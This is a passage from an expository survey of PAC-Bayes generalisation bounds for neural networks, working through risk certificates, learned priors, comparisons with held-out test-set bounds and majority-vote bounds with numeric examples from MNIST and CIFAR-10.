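Only step 3 involves chance, through *Z*(*S*), which depends on the prior and the sample but not on the posterior. Step 4 always holds for every posterior. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this approach as a replacement for the union bound, an older method that adds up a separate failure probability for every candidate. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely candidate networks, the union bound gives each a failure probability of *δ*/1,000, which results in a penalty of 6.9 nats. The PAC-Bayes penalty is that large only if the posterior puts all its probability on a single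 network, and it is smaller if the posterior is spread over many. PAC-Bayes also works for a continuous range of weights, which the union bound cannot handle.

Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He improved the bound by replacing ln(2*n*) with ln(2√*n*) and the divisor *n* − 1 with *n*. With 10,000 examples, these changes lower the failure probability for the same bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

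Researchers have long asked whether the remaining ln(2√*n*) is necessary. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) showed that replacing kl in the proof with another convex function cannot give a tighter bound on average than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without this term. They left open whether the bound is still valid without the term. The answer matters mostly for small samples, because the term adds 0.08 to the right-hand side with 30 examples but only 0.0001 with 60,000.

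### From the inequality to a number

The theorem limits kl, and a user can calculate a limit on the risk itself from this. If *r* is the empirical risk and *K* is the right-hand side of the inequality, the risk certificate is the largest *p* for which kl(*r*‖*p*) is at most *K*. No formula gives this value, but kl increases as *p* moves above *r*, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

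*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a fully connected network trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, with a prior centred on random weights. The random classifier had an empirical risk of 0.0951, and the KL divergence divided by *n* was 0.1383, so the divergence was about 8,300 nats. With *δ* = 0.025, the confidence term adds less than 0.0002, so *K* is about 0.1385. Almost all of the penalty therefore comes from the divergence between posterior and prior, and accepting a higher failure probability would barely tighten the bound.

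Trying values of *p* gives kl(0.0951‖0.2) = 0.041, kl(0.0951‖0.3) = 0.123 and kl(0.0951‖0.4) = 0.235. The answer lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and repeatedly halving this interval gives the published certificate of 0.3155. The random classifier's error rate on the separate test images was 9.2%, so the certificate was correct but more than three times the test error rate.

The empirical risk also takes work to find, because it is an average over infinitely many weight settings. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues drew *m* = 150,000 settings and averaged their error rates. This average can differ from the exact one, so they used a second inequality, which holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*′ over the draws:

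$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\text{average over the draws}\,\|\,\hat R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}.$$

With *δ*′ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.000035. Inverting it in the same way adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the empirical risk. The published 0.0951 appears to include this increase already, since combining 0.0951 with *K* reproduces the certificate. With 1,000 draws, the increase would have been about three percentage points. The two failure probabilities sum to 0.035, so the certificate holds with probability at least 96.5% over both the sample and the weight draws.

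### Simpler formulas

Training by gradient descent is easier with an explicit formula. Researchers obtain one by replacing kl with something smaller that they can solve for the risk. The result is always a valid limit, but a looser one. Four such formulas are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{square-root:}\quad & r+\sqrt{K/2}\\
\text{quadratic:}\quad & \Big(\sqrt{r+K/2}+\sqrt{K/2}\Big)^2\\
\text{tighter refined Pinsker:}\quad & \text{the quadratic form with } K(1-r)\text{ in place of }K\\
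\text{refined Tolstikhin–Seldin:}\quad & r+K+\sqrt{2rK}.
\end{aligned}$$

The square-root form follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(*r*‖*p*) ≥ 2(*p* − *r*)², and is a version of McAllester's original bound. The quadratic form uses (*p* − *r*)²/(2*p*) instead. Another common version, the PAC-Bayes-*λ* bound, has an adjustable number *λ* and equals the quadratic form at the best *λ*. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) gives the last two formulas. The table compares them on the MNIST case and on an invented case with an empirical risk of 0.02 and *K* = 0.001.

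| Method | MNIST case | Small-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | 0.3155 | 0.0269 |
| Square-root | 0.358 | 0.0424 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.396 | 0.0273 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | 0.419 | 0.0273 |
| Quadratic | 0.447 | 0.0274 |

The square-root form is the best of the four formulas in the MNIST case and by far the worst in the small-risk case. An observed error rate varies less from sample to sample when the true rate is near zero than when it is near one half, so kl(*r*‖*p*) is steeper near zero. When *p* is close to *r*, it is roughly (*p* − *r*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)). At a risk of 0.02, the factor in front of (*p* − *r*)² is about 25. The square-root form comes from Pinsker's inequality, which uses a factor of 2, the value at *p* = 0.5, for every risk. The quadratic form drops only the 1 − *p*, which hardly matters at small risks but loosens the bound more at larger ones.

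The square-root and quadratic forms give the same bound when that bound is 0.25. The quadratic form is tighter when the bounds are below 0.25, and the square-root form is tighter when they are above it. In the MNIST case, the square-root form is tighter because the bounds are above 0.25, even though the empirical risk is under 10%.

The limits differ most when the classifier makes no errors on the sample. With *K* = 0.001, the exact and refined Tolstikhin–Seldin limits are both 0.001, the quadratic limit is 0.002 and the square-root limit is 0.022. Halving *K* halves the first three limits but reduces the square-root limit by only 29%.

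García-Pérez and colleagues proved that their two formulas are always at least as tight as the older ones they refine. They also found that, for every combination of *r* and *K*, the tightest of the formulas they studied is either the square-root form or one of the two new ones. The exact inversion is the better choice for anyone who only wants a certificate for a finished network, and it takes a computer a fraction of a second.

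### The Bayes posterior as the minimiser of a bound

PAC-Bayes bounds resemble the ELBO because both can be derived from the inequality in step 4. If *φ*(*w*) is the log-likelihood ln *p*(*D* | *w*), the average of $e^{\varphi}$ over the prior is the evidence *p*(*D*), and step 4 shows that the ELBO cannot exceed ln *p*(*D*). This result concerns only the data already in hand and holds with certainty. A PAC-Bayes bound also needs the steps that involve the random sample, because it concerns new data.

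The penalties also take different forms. Dividing the negative ELBO by *n* gives the average log loss plus KL/*n*, while McAllester's penalty is roughly √(KL/(2*n*)). For the MNIST network above, KL/*n* is 0.138 and √(KL/(2*n*)) is 0.263. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) compares the evidence with McAllester's bound for log loss and finds that they differ only in the form of this penalty.

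Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, showed that the two approaches can coincide exactly. They used a bound by Olivier Catoni (2007), which has a number *β* > 0 that the user must fix before seeing the sample:

$$R(Q)\le\frac{1}{1-e^{-\beta}}\left[1-\exp\left(-\beta\hat R(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)\right].$$

For a fixed *β*, the posterior *Q* that minimises $\beta n\hat R(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ gives the lowest bound. Suppose the log loss always lies between *a* and *b*. If we rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and set *β* to *b* − *a*, this expression equals the total log loss plus the KL divergence, apart from a constant. That sum is the negative ELBO, so the posterior from Bayes' rule minimises it, and its minimum is −ln *p*(*D*).

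The bound also falls as the evidence rises, which gives a new reason for the long-standing Bayesian practice of choosing the model with the highest evidence. Germain and colleagues fitted 15 noisy points from a sine curve with polynomials of degree 1 to 7. The KL divergence rose with every added degree, while the empirical risk fell sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly afterwards, so the evidence was highest at degree 3. On new data, the risk tended to increase beyond degree 4.

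This value of *β* has no special status in PAC-Bayes theory. Doubling it gives a posterior in which every example counts twice, much like the posteriors developers get by shrinking the KL term, and Catoni's bound is equally valid for that posterior. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) uses the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to derive a stronger version of Catoni's bound that holds for all weightings at once, with a small added penalty, so a user can choose the weighting after seeing the data.

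### Log loss has no upper limit

Log loss usually doesn't stay between *a* and *b*, because it grows without limit as the probability the network gives the correct class approaches zero. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes that this rules out the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds for Bayesian posteriors. There are two ways to avoid this problem.

One way to make the theorem apply is to cap the loss. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.00001 when calculating the loss, so it could not exceed ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. But the Bayesian weighting then gives a loose bound. If the average capped loss is 0.1, Catoni's bound with *β* = 11.5 cannot fall below about 1.1, even with unlimited data.

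The alternative is to assume something about how often large losses occur. For any number *λ* > 0 fixed in advance, Germain and colleagues start from a bound of the form

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\frac1\lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\Psi(\lambda)\right],\qquad \Psi(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R(w))}\Big].$$

The term *Ψ* depends on the unknown population, so bounding it requires an assumption about the loss. If the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its deviations from the mean are no more extreme than those of a Gaussian with variance *s*², then *Ψ*(*λ*) is at most *λ*²*s*²/(2*n*). A sub-gamma loss may have heavier tails, and a second parameter, *c*, describes them. The assumption must hold over both the population and the prior, so it must cover every network the prior might produce, including very bad ones.

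The Bayes posterior minimises this bound when *λ* = *n*. But the *Ψ* term then adds *s*²/2 for a sub-Gaussian loss, or *s*²/(2(1 − *c*)) for a sub-gamma loss with *c* below 1, and neither amount shrinks as the sample grows. Setting *λ* = √*n* makes the term shrink to zero as *n* grows, but 10,000 examples then count as only 100 in the posterior that minimises the bound. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) calls the *λ* = *n* bound interesting for its link to Bayesian inference, even though it does not converge.

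Germain and colleagues tested the bounds on artificial linear regression data, where they could calculate *s*² and *c*. Their sub-gamma bound had a permanent gap of about 0.14 nats, and the version with *λ* = √*n* gave good guarantees only above roughly 100,000 examples. For a neural network, nobody can calculate these constants without knowing the population. The correspondence therefore explains what Bayes' rule optimises but doesn't give a useful certificate for a Bayesian network's log loss.

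### Single draws and averaged predictions

The bound limits the average log loss of single draws from the posterior, but a Bayesian network predicts with the average of the draws' probabilities. Suppose two draws assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the correct class. Their losses are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the draws' average log loss, so the bound also holds for the averaged prediction. But the posterior that minimises the draws' average loss may not minimise the loss of the averaged prediction.

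*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) showed that this can make the Bayes posterior a poor choice when the model is wrong, that is, when no setting of the weights matches the true probabilities. As the data accumulate, the Bayes posterior concentrates on the single setting with the lowest expected log loss. This is the best possible outcome only if no mixture of settings predicts better, which is the case when one setting is exactly right.

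Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, and that the only two candidate networks give such patients probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both networks have the same prior probability. After 100 patients, 60 of them with pneumonia, the likelihood of the first network is 9<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>19</sup>, times that of the second. Exact Bayesian averaging therefore gives a prediction of 0.9, which is 30 points too high and has an expected log loss of 0.98. An even mixture of the two networks would give 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, and the best mixture would give 0.6 and a loss of 0.67. More data would not correct the Bayesian prediction, because it would shift even more of the posterior weight to the first network.

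Masegosa's remedy is a second-order bound, which subtracts a term for the variance of the draws' predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\bar p(y\mid x)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[R(w)]-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{w\sim Q}\big(p(y\mid x,w)\big)}{2\max_w p(y\mid x,w)^2}\right].$$

Here *R* is the expected log loss, $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction, and the averages without a subscript are over new data. Minimising this bound favours draws that disagree. In the X-ray example, the correction is too small to help, and the minimum still puts all the weight on the first network. Masegosa also derived a tighter version, which would put about 14% of the weight on the second network with unlimited data. That would lower the stated probability from 0.9 to 0.79 and the loss from 0.98 to 0.77, but the prediction would still be overconfident.

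Masegosa tested both versions on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using networks with 20 hidden units. The tasks were to classify each image and to predict its lower half from its upper half. Training with the variance term generally gave a lower log loss on test data than standard variational inference, and the tighter version reduced the loss further. The exception was classification on CIFAR-10, where no variational method outperformed a single network. Small ensembles trained with the variance term did best overall. Their members started from identical weights and were trained on the same minibatches, so only the variance term could make them differ.

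This offers another explanation for the success of deep ensembles, whose random starting points may provide the disagreement that the Bayes posterior loses as it concentrates. But it does not explain the cold posterior effect, because the variance term favours a wider posterior and Wenzel and colleagues got better predictions from a narrower one. The second-order bound on new data also contains a term like *Ψ* that depends on the unknown population. This term does not change with the posterior, so developers can minimise the bound without knowing it, but they cannot calculate a certificate from the bound.

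## Training on the bound, choosing the prior, and comparison with held-out data

In the MNIST example above, the KL divergence accounted for almost all of the gap between the empirical risk and the certificate. To tighten the bound, a developer mainly has to keep the posterior close to the prior, which gets harder as the network gets larger.

### Why small changes to a million weights add up

When every weight has the same spread *σ* in the posterior as in the prior, the earlier Gaussian formula reduces to

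$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{i}\frac{(\mu_{Q,i}-\mu_{P,i})^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A weight that moves by half the prior's spread adds 0.125 nats to the divergence, so a million such weights add 125,000. With 60,000 training examples, that is about 2.1 nats per example. Even a network with no training errors would then have a certificate of 88%, close to the 90% error rate of guessing among ten classes. If each weight moved by a full spread, the certificate would be 99.98%. Halving every spread without moving the weights also adds 0.32 nats per weight, which gives a certificate of 99.5%.

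Certifying an error rate of 5% with no training errors requires the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior to be at most about 3,070 nats for the whole network. Shared equally among a million weights, this lets each weight move about 8% of the prior's standard deviation from the prior mean. A wider prior reduces the divergence from moving the weights, but the posterior usually has to stay narrow to classify well, and the larger difference in width then adds to the divergence.

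### The first useful bounds for large networks

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, Langford and Caruana (2001) reduced the divergence by giving each weight as much random variation as possible without raising the training error much. They trained a network, then searched for the largest change to each weight that raised the training error by no more than, for example, one percentage point. The sizes of these changes set the relative spreads of the weights in the posterior. The resulting bounds were much tighter than the best ones for deterministic networks, but the networks had only two hidden units. In a large network, changing any single weight often barely affects the training error, so testing weights one at a time does not show how much they can all vary together.

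Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, replaced this search with gradient descent on the bound. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. Their networks classified MNIST digits as 0–4 or 5–9 and were trained on 55,000 images. They first trained an ordinary network, then adjusted the mean and spread of every weight for 200,000 steps to minimise the square-root form of the bound. For this they replaced the 0-1 loss with a smooth one, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every predicted class the same, so the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient.

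Centring the prior on the network's random initial weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. One reason is that reordering the hidden units, along with their weights, does not change the network's output. A prior centred on zero gives equal probability to all 600! orderings of 600 units, so a posterior concentrated on one of them can add ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats, to the KL divergence. A prior centred on the initial weights already favours one ordering, and the bound remains valid because those weights do not depend on the data.

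| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | KL divergence | Test error of random classifier | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,601 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,401 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 471,601 | 201,131 | 50.3% | Vacuous |

The second network has five times as many weights as the first, but its divergence is only 66% larger. Optimising the bound leaves weights near the prior when the task can be learned without moving them. The third row shows that the bound can be used to distinguish learning from memorising. Ordinary training fitted even random labels with an error rate of 0.7%, but this required moving the weights so far that the bound became vacuous. For true labels, the bounds were still several times higher than the limits of about 3% obtained from held-out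 images for the same task.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior can be much closer to the posterior if it has already been trained on the task. The theorem allows this as long as the prior does not depend on the examples used to calculate the certificate. Researchers have used such data-dependent priors for simpler classifiers since at least 2007, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later applied them to neural networks.

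1. Split the training data. For MNIST, they used 30,000 images to learn the prior and kept 30,000 for the certificate.
2. Train an ordinary network on the first part, with dropout to limit overfitting. Its weights become the means of the prior, and every weight gets the same spread, chosen from a list between 0.005 and 0.1.
3. Start the posterior at the prior and train it by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, using the same random draws and gradients as Bayes by Backprop. This step uses all 60,000 images, with the capped log loss in place of the 0-1 loss.
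4. Calculate the certificate as in the earlier MNIST example, but measure the empirical risk on the second part only.

Using half the data for the prior roughly doubles how much each nat of divergence adds to the certificate, because the divergence is divided by half as many examples. But the reported divergence per example fell from 0.1039 to 0.0001 nats for a four-layer MNIST network, so splitting the data was clearly worthwhile.

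| Data and network | Prior | Test error of random classifier | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | Random initial weights | 5.13% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Learned on 50% of the data | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned on 50% of the data | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned on 70% of the data | 14.6% | 18.1% |

These results come from training on the quadratic form of the bound. On CIFAR-10, the square-root form gave a tighter certificate of 16.7%, with a test error of 14.8%.

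The published certificates for learned priors appear slightly too low. For the last row, inverting the bound with the reported error and divergence, and a confidence term for the 15,000 images used, gives 18.2%. If the paper divided the divergence by all 50,000 training images instead of those 15,000, the correct figure would be 20.6%. For MNIST, the same corrections give at most 1.7%.

Dziugaite and Roy published an earlier method in 2018 that used the whole training set to learn the prior. It relied on differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example, and added a correction to the bound for using the data twice. On MNIST, its tightest certificate was 21%, for a classifier with a test error of 12%. With the same architecture, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the data instead and obtained a certificate of 2.8% and a test error of 2.0%.

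### Certificates without a learned prior

García-Pérez and colleagues tried to improve certificates without learning the prior from data. Instead of training on a simpler formula, they calculated the gradient of the exact certificate. If *r* is the empirical risk, *K* the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and *p* the certificate, then

$$\nabla p=\frac{\left(\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}-\ln\frac{r}{p}\right)\nabla r+\nabla K}{\frac{1-r}{1-p}-\frac{r}{p}}.$$

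In the earlier MNIST example, with *r* = 0.0951 and *p* = 0.3155, the formula multiplies ∇*r* by 1.45 and ∇*K* by 0.98. Lowering the empirical risk by one percentage point therefore improves the certificate by about 1.4 points. Reducing the divergence by 600 nats, or 0.01 per training example, improves it by about one point.

Training still needs the gradient of the error rate *r*, which García-Pérez and colleagues estimated from the log loss. Because *r* was roughly proportional to the log loss during training, they multiplied the gradient of the log loss by a running estimate of the ratio. On MNIST, this lowered the certificate from 35.6% to 32.5%. When they also tuned the weight of the KL term, all three training objectives they compared reached 31.5%, almost exactly the result of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for the same architecture. The choice of objective therefore made little difference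 once the KL weight was tuned.

On CIFAR-10, the best certificates were 74% to 76%, for networks with four or five layers and between about 10,000 and 316,000 weights. These networks had error rates of nearly 60% even on the training data. Networks with nine or more layers gave vacuous bounds, because training reached its lowest bound by leaving the posterior at the prior.

The 2025 paper describes these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which is wrong, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already published tighter ones using learned priors. The conference version (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026, in *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*) narrows the claim to the first bounds on the 0-1 loss that do not use learned priors. This narrower claim is also doubtful, because Lotfi and colleagues published bounds for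 CIFAR-10 in 2022 based on compressing the network.

### A train-test split in disguise?

García-Pérez and colleagues avoided learned priors because they consider the method equivalent to a train-test split on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10. In their view, the posterior hardly moves from the prior and classifies no better, so the PAC-Bayes calculation only adds complexity. The MNIST results fit this view, since the network at the centre of the learned prior already had the same test error as the posterior, 1.04%.

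Held-out data also give a guarantee. If a fixed network has an error rate *r* on *n* examples that had no influence on it, the Chernoff test-set bound limits its true error rate *p*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, by

$$\mathrm{kl}(r\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

To compare this with the CIFAR-10 certificate, consider the prior network, which trained on 35,000 images and was wrong on 14.9% of the test images. Assume for illustration that it is also wrong on 14.9% of the other 15,000 training images, and that nobody used those images to choose between networks. With *δ* = 0.035, the same total failure probability as for the PAC-Bayes certificate, the right-hand side is 0.00022 and the limit is about 15.7%. This is tighter than the published 18.1%, even though the posterior had a slightly lower test error of 14.6%. On MNIST, the same calculation gives 1.2%, compared with a certificate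 of 1.55%.

When the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound differs from the Chernoff bound only by an extra ln(2√*n*)/*n*. In the CIFAR-10 example, this term raises the limit from 15.7% to about 16.2%, if the prior is narrow enough for its draws to be as accurate as the network at its centre. Moving the posterior away from the prior improves the certificate only if the error rate falls by enough to offset the increase in divergence. The error rate apparently did not fall by enough in this example, since the square-root objective moved the posterior less than the quadratic one and gave a better certificate.

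Langford (2005) had already recommended test-set bounds for reporting a classifier's performance. The CIFAR-10 arithmetic supports that advice for someone who has plenty of labelled data and only wants a tight bound on the error rate.

### When a learned prior is necessary

A learned prior can still give a tighter bound than any data-free prior. *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) studies bounds that increase in proportion to the KL divergence. For these bounds, the best data-free prior is the average of the posteriors that training would produce on every possible sample. Calculating this prior requires knowing the population, but it shows the limit of what a data-free prior could achieve.

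Even this ideal prior can give a vacuous bound. In one constructed problem, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples, each with 1,000 inputs that contain only noise. The step size falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the earliest examples affect the weights most. The first 24 contribute 98% of the variance that the noise adds to the weights. A prior based on those 24 examples can account for this noise, which a data-free prior cannot do, and the bound calculated on the other 76 examples is then at most about 15%.

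Real networks behave somewhat similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network on all the data and again on only the first part, with the same initial weights and the same order of examples at the start. The two sets of final weights agreed more closely when the first part was larger. Priors based on the partial run gave a bound of about 11% on MNIST for posteriors centred on ordinarily trained weights, compared with 46% for the best earlier bound, which used compression.

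Dziugaite and colleagues also trained posteriors directly on the bound, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did. Both the bound and the test error kept falling until the prior used about 90% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier had a test error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while ordinary training of the same network gave an error of about 16%. Training on 90% of the data and certifying on the remaining 10% looks very much like a conventional split into training and test data. They accept that a developer who only wants the tightest bound should use most of any extra data for training and hold out a small part for testing.

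### Small samples

Holding out data hurts a classifier more when there are few examples, because it cannot learn from the ones in the test set. PAC-Bayes should therefore have its best chance of improving on held-out evaluation when datasets are small, but the details of the bounds also matter more there.

The Chernoff bound simplifies the binomial tail bound, which is the exact limit for 0-1 loss. The binomial tail bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is at least *δ*. If a classifier makes one error on 18 held-out examples and *δ* is 0.1, the binomial tail bound is 19.9% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 34.7%, even if the posterior equals the prior.

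Foong and colleagues tested how tight each kind of bound could be with about 30 to 60 examples. They created 80,000 artificial classification tasks, each with one input variable, and used them to train a separate learning algorithm for each bound. Each algorithm could adapt almost everything to the tasks, including the prior and, for some bounds, the form of the bound. This is impractical for real problems, but it gives every bound a good chance of being tight.

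The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the data to learn the prior, were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound but looser than the binomial tail bound. Foong and colleagues also proved that the usual PAC-Bayes argument cannot reproduce the binomial tail bound when the posterior equals the prior, so matching it would need a different proof technique.

However, the classifier with the best guarantee was not the most accurate. When the test-set method used 40% of the data for training and the PAC-Bayes method used the same share to learn its prior, the test-set method's true error rate was roughly twice as high. The PAC-Bayes method could use the remaining 60% both to refine its posterior and to calculate the bound. A developer with 30 examples may reasonably prefer the more accurate classifier, even though its guarantee is slightly weaker.

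### Using all the data

Training on every example helped less on CIFAR-10. With 70% of the data used for the prior, training the 15-layer posterior on all the data lowered the test error from 14.9% to 14.6%. An ordinary network trained on 95% of the data, with the rest used for validation, reached 14.1%. The KL penalty apparently kept the posterior from fully using the additional examples.

Training on the bound reduced the test error more when the prior had been learned on less data. For a nine-layer network with a prior learned on half the data, the PAC-Bayes-*λ* objective reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, with a certificate of 37.3%. The quadratic objective reduced the test error only to 24.5%, but gave a tighter certificate of 30.3%.

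A developer can certify a network on held-out data and then retrain it on all the data. The final network will probably be better, but the certificate applies only to the network before retraining. PAC-Bayes avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for every posterior at once.

### Choosing between models

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used certificates to choose training settings, which normally requires a separate validation set. They trained a convolutional network more than 600 times on 10% of MNIST, varying six settings, including the width of the prior, the dropout rate and the learning rates. Runs with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, especially among the more accurate classifiers. The relationship was weaker for the single network whose weights are set to the posterior mean, which the bound does not cover. They found a similar trend when they varied the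 number of layers and units in fully connected networks.

Trying many settings barely weakens the guarantee, since even 1,000 priors add only 6.9 nats. The developer can therefore use the same examples to train the posterior, choose the settings and certify the result.

But certificates can be misleading when the training objectives differ. With a prior centred on random weights, the four-layer MNIST network trained on the quadratic bound had a certificate of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. The same network trained on the Bayes by Backprop objective, with the KL term multiplied by 0.1, had a certificate of 36.5% and a test error of 1.5%. Choosing the lower certificate would have selected the network with more than three times the test error. The 600 runs all used the same objective and the same kind of learned prior, so they are better evidence for using certificates to choose settings within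 one method than to choose between methods.

### Explaining why networks generalise

A test set measures how well a network works on new data but does not explain why. Dziugaite and colleagues consider this the main reason to study PAC-Bayes bounds even when held-out data give tighter ones. A bound that depends on the distance from the initial weights, or on how much random variation the network tolerates, identifies a property sufficient for low error. In Dziugaite and Roy's comparison of true and random labels, for example, the architecture was the same in both cases, so the much smaller divergence for true labels could explain why one network generalised, whereas the architecture's size alone could not.

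A learned prior weakens this explanation. The bound takes the prior as given, so it can explain why further training did not cause overfitting, but not why the network at the prior's centre already worked on new data. For the MNIST network with a certificate of 1.55%, nearly all the learning happened while training the prior, which the KL divergence does not measure. The bounds with data-free priors cover all of training, but they are too loose to explain most of the network's accuracy.

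García-Pérez and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes in its current form will explain why deep learning works. The KL penalty tends to grow with the total number of weights, but a trained network may effectively use far fewer dimensions. In their experiments, the certificates varied less between random initialisations than the priors' error rates did. They take this as a sign that good solutions exist in many parts of the weight space, while the penalty confines the search to a small region around each starting point. They suggest designing bounds and architectures together so that the penalty depends less on weights the network does not need.

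## Bounds for the fixed network that is deployed

The PAC-Bayes certificates described so far cover the random classifier, which could give two different diagnoses for the same scan. Leblanc and Germain (2025) object in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that a breast cancer patient needs one consistent diagnosis. Most developers deploy a fixed network for this reason.

The bound does not cover the network at the posterior's mean, which is the obvious choice of fixed network. If a posterior is split between two good networks that have the same hidden units in a different order, averaging their weights may produce a poor network. Researchers have instead obtained guarantees for fixed classifiers by taking a vote among networks drawn from the posterior, by certifying a single draw, or by compressing the network.

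### Letting the draws vote

In a majority vote, each network in the posterior votes for a class, with a weight equal to its posterior probability, and the class with the most votes wins. For a given input, let *W* be the share of the vote held by networks that are wrong. The average of *W* over new data is the random classifier's risk, *R*(*Q*). The right class wins whenever it has more than half the vote, so the majority can be wrong only if *W* is at least one half. Markov's inequality then gives

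$$\Pr(\text{vote is wrong})\le\Pr\big(W\ge\tfrac12\big)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}[W]=2R(Q).$$

The majority vote therefore errs at most twice as often as the random classifier. The factor of two is sometimes exact. If half the networks are wrong on 10% of inputs and none are wrong on the rest, the random classifier errs 5% of the time and the vote errs 10% of the time, counting ties as errors. But the vote usually errs less often than a single randomly drawn network, so doubling the certificate tends to be pessimistic. Doubling would raise the earlier CIFAR-10 certificate from 18.1% to 36.2%.

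The averaged classifier can pick a different class from the majority vote, but the same proof works for it if *W* is the average probability that the draws give to the wrong classes. *W* still lies between 0 and 1, so PAC-Bayes can bound its mean too.

*Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) identifies the weakness of the factor-of-two bound. It ignores correlations between the networks' errors, but voting works mainly because errors on different inputs cancel out. Masegosa and colleagues took these correlations into account in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020). They used the tandem loss, the probability that two independent draws are both wrong on the same new input. For a given input this probability is *W*², so

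$$\Pr\big(W\ge\tfrac12\big)=\Pr\big(W^2\ge\tfrac14\big)\le4\,\mathbb{E}[W^2].$$

Suppose a single draw is wrong on 10% of inputs and two draws are both wrong on 2%, which is the tandem loss. The tandem bound is then 8%, while doubling the error rate gives a bound of 20%. If all the draws are wrong on the same inputs, the tandem loss is also 10% and the tandem bound rises to 40%. The tandem bound is tighter only when two draws err together less than half as often as one draw errs.

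With two classes, the tandem loss equals the error rate minus half the disagreement, which is the probability that two draws choose different classes. In the first example, the disagreement is 16%. Measuring it requires no labels, so a hospital could use scans that no doctor has diagnosed yet.

To calculate the bound from a sample, a developer applies the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to the tandem loss, counting the KL divergence twice because the loss involves pairs of draws. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the divergence is 50 nats and *δ* = 0.05. If the observed error rate is 10% on average for single draws and the observed tandem loss is 2%, the tandem bound gives a limit of 19.2%, compared with 27.1% from doubling the bound on the single-draw error. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* also gives a slightly looser formula that is easier to minimise in training.

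The tandem loss is also a better training objective than the doubled error rate. Minimising the doubled error rate gives nearly all the votes to the best networks, which removes the benefit of voting. Masegosa and colleagues found that minimising the tandem bound typically did not make the vote less accurate on new data. In the comparison in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022), the tandem bound was still among the tightest for majority votes, and several newer bounds performed about equally well. That comparison combined simple classifiers such as decision trees and logistic regression, so it provides little evidence about votes between large neural networks.

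Leblanc and Germain start from an exact equation that holds for any fixed classifier *h*. Let *a* be the random classifier's error rate on the inputs that *h* gets right, and *b* its error rate on those that *h* gets wrong. Then

$$R(Q)=b\,R(h)+a\,\big(1-R(h)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(h)=\frac{R(Q)-a}{b-a}.$$

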